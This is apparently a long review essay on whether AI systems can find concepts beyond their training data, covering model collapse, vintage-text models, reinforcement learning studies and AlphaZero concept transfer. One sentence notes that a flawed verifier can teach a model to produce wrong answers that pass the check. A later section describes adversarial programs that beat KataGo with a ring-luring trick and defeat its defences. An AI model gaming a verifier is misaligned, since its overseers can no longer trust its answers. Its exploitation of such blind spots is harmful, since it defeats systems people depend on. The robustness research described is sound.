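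The test was partly unfair because the network had little chance of learning the planets' masses, which it needed to calculate the forces. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, for the same reason that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. The star does wobble slightly in response to the planet, but the researchers rounded positions to about 0.014 of the distance between the Earth and the Sun, and even Jupiter moves the Sun by only a third of that. The lack of information about mass can't explain the whole failure, since three of the five formulas also leave out the distance, which was available to the network.

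A better explanation is that the network didn't need the law of gravity to predict the orbits. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every simulated orbit was a simple ellipse, and a network that could continue ellipses would have almost no error. Newton's law would have improved its predictions if the simulation had included close encounters between planets, because these push planets off their ellipses. This agrees with what Einstein's case suggested about the criterion argument, that training does not favour a deeper concept if a shallower one scores just as well.

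Vafa and colleagues found a similar result with the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network on 20 million game transcripts, and each network's top predicted move was legal about 90% of the time. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, its version often had pieces in the wrong places but allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. The network had tracked roughly as much of the board as it needed for its predictions.

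Researchers can push a network towards the deeper concept by building in some of the physics. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work by Pablo Lemos and others, who gave a network Newton's laws of motion and got it to recover his law of gravity from orbits. The network did not have to discover the laws of motion itself. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the plain transformer failed, and notes that it did so despite 20 billion tokens of training data.

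None of this rules out prediction leading to a deeper theory. A language model is trained on text about tides, apples and planets, and a single law that covers all of them might help it predict more than it would help a network trained only on ellipses. But the experiment shows that excellent predictions on new cases are weak evidence that a network has found the concept a physicist would use.

### Training on a model's own output

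If human records are too limited, a model might generate more training data itself. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known warning against this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text written by the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. They called this decline "model collapse".

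A much simpler case shows how it happens. Suppose a researcher wants to know the average height in a country where individual heights typically differ from the average by 7 cm. Measuring 100 people gives an estimate with a typical error of 7/√100 = 0.7 cm. The researcher then throws the measurements away, has a computer invent 100 people around the estimated average, and makes a new estimate from those. The new estimate inherits the old error and adds another of the same typical size. Independent errors combine through their squares, so after G generations the typical error is

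0.7 × √G cm

which reaches 7 cm at the hundredth generation.

The result is very different if the researcher keeps all the old data and adds each new batch to it. In the second generation the invented people make up half of the data, so their error counts for half as much. In the third generation the new batch counts for a third, and so on. The typical error is then

0.7 × √(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²) cm

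The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error stays below 0.9 cm however long the process runs. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) argues that this limit holds for many kinds of statistical model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) also concludes that the error levels off when data accumulates, whereas earlier papers had held that keeping the real data only delays the decline.

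*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) disagrees, arguing that mixing real and synthetic data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. It also finds that collapse can be worse in larger models. *Position* (2025), a paper on what "model collapse" means, responds that when synthetic data accumulate alongside real data, the real share shrinks towards zero, yet the error still doesn't grow without limit.

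The two sides are partly talking about different things. In the height example, only 1% of the data is real after 100 generations, but the error is still below 0.9 cm, so there is no collapse in the sense of error that keeps growing. However, 10,000 real measurements would have reduced the error to 0.07 cm. *Strong Model Collapse* makes this second kind of comparison, examining what is lost when some of a fixed amount of data is synthetic. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) accepts that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replace real data, but says that keeping even 1% of real data changes the outcome.

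Developers normally keep their human text, so the jackrabbit example is a poor guide to what will happen to language models. Byrnes's sealed data centre could also keep its human text, which would limit the compounding errors he worries about but would not be enough to produce progress. In the height example, the error never falls below the 0.7 cm of the original measurements, because the invented people add no new information about the country.

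A language model's output can be more useful than invented heights, because the model may draw conclusions from its data that nobody had drawn before. Something still has to separate the correct conclusions from the mistakes, as the rules of chess separated wins from losses for AlphaZero.

### Models that have never heard of the modern world

Testing Masley's doubt about negative numbers or Hassabis's question about general relativity requires a model trained only on older text. Several such models existed by 2026, but they had provided much more evidence about how difficult the test is than about what the answer is.

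*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that prompting a current model to act as if its knowledge stopped at some date does not reliably remove what it learned about later events. Researchers have to train a new model from scratch instead.

One of the largest of these is talkie, the model with the 1930 cut-off. It has 13 billion weights and learned from books, newspapers, patents, scientific journals and court decisions published before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether such a model can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computing machine in Turing's 1936 paper. Their announcement gives no results from such tests.

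Levine and colleagues did run a related test. Nobody had programmed a digital computer in 1930, so they showed vintage models a few short Python programs and asked them to write others, with 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than modern models with the same design, though larger vintage models did somewhat better than smaller ones. The researchers report that every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

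In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the function that decodes the message. It only had to change a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that mostly copies the example with slight variations could also make that change in 100 attempts.

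The facts Talkie learned about later events, such as the division of Germany after the Second World War, could have come from misdated documents, or just from a later editor's introduction or footnote in an old book. Modern text-recognition software could also have added them, because it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old pages it transcribes.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to measure leaks of later text into a historical model's training data. Its test set contains 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, and a model that can answer questions about events after its cut-off date has probably seen later text. Descriptions of events also become harder for these models to predict at around their cut-off dates, as expected. This method works for wars and elections, but it would be less likely to detect a single footnote that mentions curved space, which could be enough for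 a model to "discover" general relativity.

Failures are also hard to interpret. Talkie's 260 billion tokens are less than 2% of what Meta used for Llama 3.1, and many of them are garbled. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City comes out as "Emerald Cit4". In a controlled comparison, a model trained on text from ordinary scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same text typed out by people, although simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, with the same design and amount of training as talkie. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half the gap. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original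 ChatGPT. That model would be a fairer test, but it would still be far weaker than the best models of 2026.

In some answers, these models seem to interpret unfamiliar things through the ideas in their training texts. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese. When asked about the internet, it wrote about manufacturing quotas in the style of Qing dynasty officials. It explained artificial intelligence through Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma, and Bitcoin through the ritual use of jade. But the model had been given only the words, with no explanation of them, so these answers don't show that it cannot go beyond the ideas in its texts. A Qing official asked the same questions would also have had to guess, and might have guessed much the same things.

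Apparent successes need the same care. Hla's model, whose training data stopped at 1900, generated a description of light breaking up into independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But Newton had proposed in the early eighteenth century that light consists of small particles, and the idea appears in many books printed before 1900. The model may have been repeating an old theory that happened to suit the new experiment. Einstein's contribution was to tie the energy of each quantum to the light's frequency, which gave a formula that experimenters could test.

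A simpler approach is to test current models on science published after their training cut-off dates. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI research agents on problems drawn from 30 papers, some published before each model's cut-off and some after. The agents did worse on the later papers, and the paper concludes that they are powerful at retrieving and combining knowledge but can't yet drive discovery on their own. The drop could also come from memory, though. If the earlier papers were in the agents' training data, their scores on those papers were too high, and the later scores are a more accurate measure of their ability. AI systems have also solved open problems in mathematics, whose answers weren't in any training data, but those systems were trained with reinforcement learning as well as on text.

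A fair test of discovery would also have to record the wrong answers. A vintage model sampled ten thousand times might propose light quanta once, among thousands of other explanations of the photoelectric effect that sound equally good. If the experimenter picks out the right one because they know what Einstein found, the experimenter has made most of the discovery. The model would deserve more credit if it proposed the idea often, or if it could identify the idea as the one worth pursuing using only the evidence available in 1900.

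## Does reinforcement learning teach anything the base model lacked?

The AI systems that solved open problems in mathematics learned to predict human text before they went through reinforcement learning. A defender of the data argument can therefore say that reinforcement learning only brought out what the models had already absorbed from people. Researchers have been testing this claim since 2025, mostly on small models from which they can sample thousands of attempts.

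### How rewards change a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats four steps:

1. The model gets a problem with a checkable answer and writes several attempts, often eight.
2. A verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the attempts that beat the average more likely and the others less likely.

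A widely used algorithm called GRPO gives attempt i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ the average reward of the group and s their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. If one attempt in eight is right, r̄ is 0.125 and s is about 0.33, so the right attempt scores +2.6 and each wrong one −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the algorithm has nothing to strengthen or weaken. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems a model most needs to learn from are the ones most likely to have this result.

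A solution that the model finds once in a million attempts will almost never earn a reward during reinforcement learning. It can still become more likely, because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on easier problems changes how it handles hard ones. A solution that never appears at the start may appear later and earn a reward. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

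### What many attempts can show

Researchers usually measure the range of problems a model can solve by pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over a set of problems. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt at any problem in a test. It scores 1% at k = 1 and 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, at k = 256. If training makes it always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, it scores 50% at every k. The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants a single answer, but the base model scores higher from 69 attempts onward.

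When the two curves cross, the trained model can no longer solve some problems that the base model could solve with enough attempts. The trained model may still have learned something new, because pass@k is an average across problems. If the base model can solve 80 of 100 problems and the trained model can solve 60, 10 of those 60 could be problems that the base model never solved.

A high score at large k can also come from luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 23% chance of answering a given problem correctly within 256 attempts, and a 64% chance within 1,024.

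### The case for mere sharpening

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The mathematics models were Llama 3.1 8B and several versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models generally caught up and overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts.

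In one run, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model could solve. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed. Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' scores. When they read the reasoning behind the base model's right answers to 25 hard school-level problems, Yue and colleagues found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

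Yue et al. (2025) concluded that the base model limits what a model can do after reinforcement learning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised scores at every number of attempts per problem they tested. They attribute the limit on reinforcement learning to the number of possible continuations in language, which is so large that a model seldom finds a reward far from what it already tends to write, whereas Go has few enough moves for a program to learn from scratch.

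Some later work supports this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with a billion weights through 13 stages of training. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its reasoning and could detect them from the network's internal activity about equally well at every stage. They take this to mean that training did not change how the model represents a mistake. But the model's score with one attempt rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there may have been little change to find. A test for arithmetic mistakes would also not detect a new way of solving problems.

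### Gains hidden by losses

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through training instead of relying on the average. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable. Yue's totals would show only the net loss.

They also explain why the losses grow with training. If a model gets one attempt in eight right, its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is only about 10⁻¹⁵ short of 1. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise the score at 256 attempts, but it keeps making the model's most common solutions more likely and rarer ones less likely. In their main run, between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, the one-attempt score on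 two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Unlike GRPO, their algorithm penalises failures even when every attempt fails. The model therefore improved by becoming less likely to repeat its mistakes, without any successful attempts to copy.

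This is good evidence against treating a falling curve as proof that nothing new was learned, but it doesn't show that the base model couldn't have produced the new solutions. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the problems that seemed to become solvable.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture in chess. The researchers trained language models on human games, showed them examples of reasoning about positions, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, this reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened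 wrong moves, and the score with 16 attempts hardly improved for any model but the smallest. A move with a probability of 5% has a better than even chance of appearing in 16 attempts, so Yue could fairly call some of these increases sharpening.

### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

Mingjie Liu and colleagues disagreed with Yue in *ProRL* (2025). They argued that with prolonged reinforcement learning, a model can solve some problems that its base model fails even with a great many attempts. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this expansion in what a model can solve appears on tasks the base model knows less well.

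Nguyen and colleagues think both findings can be right, and illustrate this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. They first trained it on a dataset where the most common digit appeared about sixteen times as often as the rarest, then rewarded it for naming digits correctly. When they concentrated the rewards on rare digits, pass@k rose at first, then fell because the network was forgetting the common ones. Pass@k did not fall for a network that started from random weights, because it had no earlier learning to forget.

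Mathematics and programming resemble the common digits because base models have already trained on a lot of both, so reinforcement learning can make a model lose the ability to solve more problems than it learns to solve. On unfamiliar puzzles, the model has little ability to lose. Recognising digits is very different from reasoning, but this explanation fits what Chen and colleagues found when they tracked individual problems.

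Models can also need long training before they improve on unfamiliar tasks. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes several models that made almost no progress on new programming tasks for a long stretch of training and then improved abruptly, so a run stopped earlier would have looked like a failure.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) blames an earlier stage of training. Developers often train a model to copy worked solutions before rewarding it, which may leave little for reinforcement learning to discover on the same questions. When the researchers skipped that stage and applied rewards directly to a partly trained base model, its scores rose with both one attempt and 32. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue's mathematics models had no such stage either.

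### Combining known skills

Experiments on ordinary mathematics can't easily show whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new, because nobody knows exactly what the base model was trained on. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using invented functions that transform strings of characters. The researchers first taught a language model each function separately, then rewarded it for working out the result of applying one function after another.

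The model learned to handle combinations it had not seen, including chains longer than any in its training. The skill carried over to a different task if the model could already perform that task's basic operations. Training it to predict the same data as text had none of these effects. Yuan and colleagues report in a post about the work that rewarding it for single functions did not have them either, so the model had to practise combining functions to learn the skill. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found similar results with tasks on lists and other data structures.

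Other groups got less encouraging results. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved separate mathematical skills, but the gains did not reliably extend to problems that needed two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that a model which had seen examples of two-part problems learned to solve longer ones, while a model with the same separate skills but no such examples did not improve.

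*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers the best explanation so far of why these results differ. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 47213 into 72134 and then into 02134. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each.

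Reinforcement learning left both Qwen models at zero and raised Google's Gemma to 48% with one attempt per problem. Qu found that before any rewards, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. Those rare successes seem to have been enough for learning to start. After training on 100 worked combinations, one of the Qwen models solved 6% of the test problems, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%.

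Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on the base model. If the model already produces whole solutions, rewards make them more common. If it has the parts but seldom puts them together, rewards can teach it to combine them, as long as it sometimes succeeds. If it lacks one of the parts, it probably needs other training first. Qu's experiment was small and artificial, and Qu has not yet shown that testing the separate parts predicts anything that counting whole solutions doesn't. Still, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports the same pattern with a larger set of functions. Rewards alone left accuracy below 3%, whereas warm-up training on combinations brought it to about 40% and rewards then raised it to about 50%.

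If a model can't find any correct solutions itself, the first ones have to come from elsewhere. Cai and colleagues had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems at or just past the edge of what each model could do, trained the model on them, then applied rewards, and ran this cycle three times. Pass@256 ended an average of 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The models passed their old limits with a teacher's help, so the result is little evidence of what they could discover alone.

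### Steps that nobody demonstrated

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report clearer evidence that a model can find new procedures without a teacher. They invented rules for rewriting strings and trained a small network from scratch on single steps, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule shortens "ae" to "c", and another shortens "bc" to "a". The network had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, that was too few tokens to apply the rules one at a time.

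The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the network could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts by merging steps, for example by shortening "bae" directly to "a". No training example had contained a merged step, and the reward depended only on the layout of the answer and the final letter. The rewarded problems didn't include the two hardest groups, so the network learned to merge steps on easier ones.

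Merging came much more easily to networks whose initial training contained several shortening steps in a row than to networks that saw the same proportion of these steps scattered throughout.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a language model, on simplifying logic circuits. The model again learned merged steps, and on 7 of 9 test circuits it correctly used one that its training had neither demonstrated nor required. This step reduces "X or (Y xor Y)" to X. It works because xor is true only when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so "Y xor Y" is always false.

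A merged step is a concept in the sense used here, because it lets the network handle strings it has never seen. The base model, for practical purposes, lacked it. But anyone who knew the rules could have worked it out in a minute, so it was new only to the network. The same is true of every experiment described so far, since the researchers chose problems whose answers they could already check.

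### Is a one-in-a-million answer a discovery?

A language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so it has some chance of writing any text, including a proof of any provable theorem. If that counted as already having the answer, training could never add anything. The question therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts, and researchers set very different limits. Qu counts a solution that turns up once in 100,000 attempts as one that training merely amplifies. Yue and colleagues drew at most 1,024 samples for their main curves, so they would have recorded that solution as missing about 99 times out of 100.

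Reinforcement learning changes a model more than its effect on single tokens suggests. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that rewards mostly reorder tokens that were already plausible under the base model, and rarely promote unlikely ones. But suppose a solution depends on 20 choices, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will get all 20 right only about once in a million attempts. A model that gets them right every time has learned something important, even if each correct choice was already plausible under the base model.

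Finding a rare correct answer also depends on being able to recognise it. If a base model produces a correct proof once in a million attempts, someone with a proof checker could run it 700,000 times and have about an even chance of finding one. Without the checker, they would not know whether any attempt was correct. Picking one attempt out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, which come from the verifier rather than from human text. Reinforcement learning then stores the result in the model's weights, so the model can often solve similar problems without the search. This requires a sound verifier, because a flawed one can teach the model to produce wrong answers that pass the check.

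Sharpening can therefore lead to discovery. If a base model has a one-in-a-million chance of proving a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove, a search that finds the proof has produced a new result. Even if Yue's conclusion held for every model, it would not support the data argument, because the base model's limit may lie beyond what people know. New concepts are harder to find this way, because a search keeps only what its verifier can score, and a proof checker can't score a fruitful definition until something is proved with it.

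People may learn in a similar way. Yuan and colleagues compare their models' progress with the way people build new skills out of old ones, and Abdulsalam and colleagues compare merged steps to the familiar groups of pieces that experienced chess players recognize at a glance. Mathematicians also try many ideas, most of them combinations of things they have learned, and keep the few that work. We can't measure pass@k for a person, because people remember their earlier attempts. So we can't tell whether Einstein's earlier work gave him an idea he couldn't have had before or made an unlikely idea more likely.

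People seem to need fewer successes than these models to learn a useful trick. Someone who stumbles on one can often use it again the same afternoon, while the models needed many rounds of rewards. People who are stuck also make up easier problems for themselves, as mathematicians do when they try a special case first. In these experiments the researchers chose the easier problems, and without them the models would have earned no reward on the hardest ones. A system working on an open problem would have to find its own easier problems.

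## Do machines hold concepts that people lack, and can people learn them?

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the models learned skills that were new to them but not to people. Go and chess programs are a better place to look for concepts that people lack, because they have played better than any person for years. But their strength doesn't prove that they have such concepts, since a program could win by applying familiar ideas more accurately or looking further ahead.

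### Move 37 and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players had long avoided such moves because they give the opponent a lot of territory along the side. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo could make such estimates because one of its networks had first trained on 30 million moves from experts' games. According to Google's *AlphaGo*, that network could predict the human move 57% of the time.

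An unlikely move is weak evidence of a new concept. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game was as unlikely as move 37, and it won him the game. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people have yet to understand the general concept behind move 37. There may not be one, since AlphaGo also searched ahead from that particular position. One move fits many possible patterns, and it would take more examples to tell which, if any, the program was using.

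*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did but was a much weaker player.

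In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the new method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". People still supplied the rules, a network design suited to a 19 × 19 grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. They also had to choose how to score games, because the rules people usually use give no definite result if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. The researchers used a stricter set that can score any final position. In this small way, people fixed the criterion for success in advance, but the scoring rules contained no guidance on how to play well.

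AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. It also learned some familiar ideas in a different order than people do. Beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases another's stones in a zigzag across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. Learning concepts in a different order is therefore not evidence that the final concepts differ.

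Human players seem to have learned from these programs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that people's play improved after superhuman programs appeared. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They added random stones and used the Go program KataGo to judge which areas changed hands together. In professional games, this "tension" was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed above its pre-2008 level.

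The rise began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee, so AlphaGo can't fully explain it, although weaker programs were already improving by then. Professionals may also have improved at complicated positions just by practising against stronger opponents and memorising their moves. To find out whether people can learn a machine's concept, researchers need to identify the concept, teach it and test whether people can apply it to new positions.

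### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether four of the world's best chess players could learn concepts from AlphaZero. A revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in *PNAS* in 2025.

For any chess position, each layer of AlphaZero's network produces a list of numbers called activations, written z. One late layer has 16,384 of them. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to another list of the same length, the concept vector v. Multiplying v and z entry by entry and adding the results gives a score, v · z, which should be high in positions where the concept is present.

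They had no labels for concepts that nobody knew, so they used AlphaZero's own choices. They compared the line of play that its search preferred with rejected ones and looked for the vector with the smallest ‖v‖₁ that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

where z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t moves into the preferred line, z⁻ₜ for those at the same point in a rejected line, and T for the length of the line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in v, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. (A vector made up entirely of zeros would meet the condition as written, so the search has to exclude it.) If AlphaZero prefers a line because it gives its pieces more room, for example, a vector that measures room should satisfy the condition. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

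The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's games and kept those where two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured concepts the program had learned late in training. Many of the resulting vectors still represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so the researchers then used two filters.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn each candidate concept. Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, choosing one that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students improved much more after this training than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

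The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main patterns in each set of activations, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters. Because the test compares games rather than players' knowledge, an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom get to use could pass it.

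The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all winners of world titles. Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Solved before | Solved after |
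|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

On one concept, a grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the practice puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and only then retreated to the same square. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, so White could soundly sacrifice the queen several moves later. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses, but the grandmaster was surprised to see it done in such positions, and found one of AlphaZero's ideas for this concept useful but "not natural".

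Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the lesson, but rejected the right move in a new puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to material and to getting the king to safety early. If so, part of the difference between AlphaZero and people is in how they weigh familiar concepts rather than in the concepts themselves.

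Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The gains add up to 11 puzzles across 13 concepts, with eight up, three level and two down. If each concept counts as one observation, gains that vary this much must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, rather than seven. It is probably still real, but it is based on about a hundred puzzles.

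The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. When the researchers taught networks, they compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions. They did not do this with the grandmasters, who may have improved just by learning to look for strange quiet moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think such experienced players already look for them. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts would have shown how much of the gain came from the concepts.

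The study is therefore good evidence that the best players can learn something from AlphaZero's examples, but weaker evidence that they learned concepts new to chess. The researchers say it is unclear exactly what the puzzles for a single concept have in common.

### Explaining an engine's moves

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, later tried to put such patterns into words. They asked language models why the chess engine Stockfish preferred one move to another. Each answer had to be a short program that returns "true" for positions where the engine's advantage survives and "false" for those where it doesn't. The researchers tested each program on new positions, including some reached by playing the right move and then losing the advantage through a later mistake. Each program's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups of positions.

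The models did badly. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1%, often by using irrelevant details such as the squares the queens stood on. Press and Golubev then had each model propose general patterns over 100 rounds, and kept those that were more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. When the explanations drew on these patterns, Fable 5's score rose to 29.6%, the highest among the eight models tested.

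Most of the patterns were familiar, such as being ahead in material or having two bishops against one, but a few were odd. One pattern from Anthropic's Opus 5 applies when the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent than for the player. People can easily understand this rule, but applying it during a game would be tedious.

Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations 59.9% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference. The low scores don't show that Stockfish has concepts people lack, because some good moves may work for reasons that apply only in one position, and no general pattern would capture those reasons.

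### A superhuman program's blind spot

A machine's concepts can also differ from people's because the machine is wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the program.

Its best trick was to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. A reasonably good human player can easily see the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

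KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: adding these positions, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different network design. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring trick.

KataGo's way of judging whether stones are safe worked in millions of ordinary games but failed on groups of stones that form a ring, where the human concept is better. A program can therefore get superhuman results on average even if some of its concepts are worse than people's in certain positions. KataGo may still have a concept of safety, since people's concepts also fail in unusual cases.

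A mistake like KataGo's could pass both filters used in the search for new concepts in AlphaZero. It would look novel because it would hardly ever appear in human games, and a student network could learn to copy it. The grandmasters' puzzles also used AlphaZero's move as the right answer. AlphaZero is unlikely to have blundered in most of them, but a good test would include an independent check of the moves and an attempt to trick the program into misusing the concept.

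### Clever Hans and the Actually Smart Hans Problem

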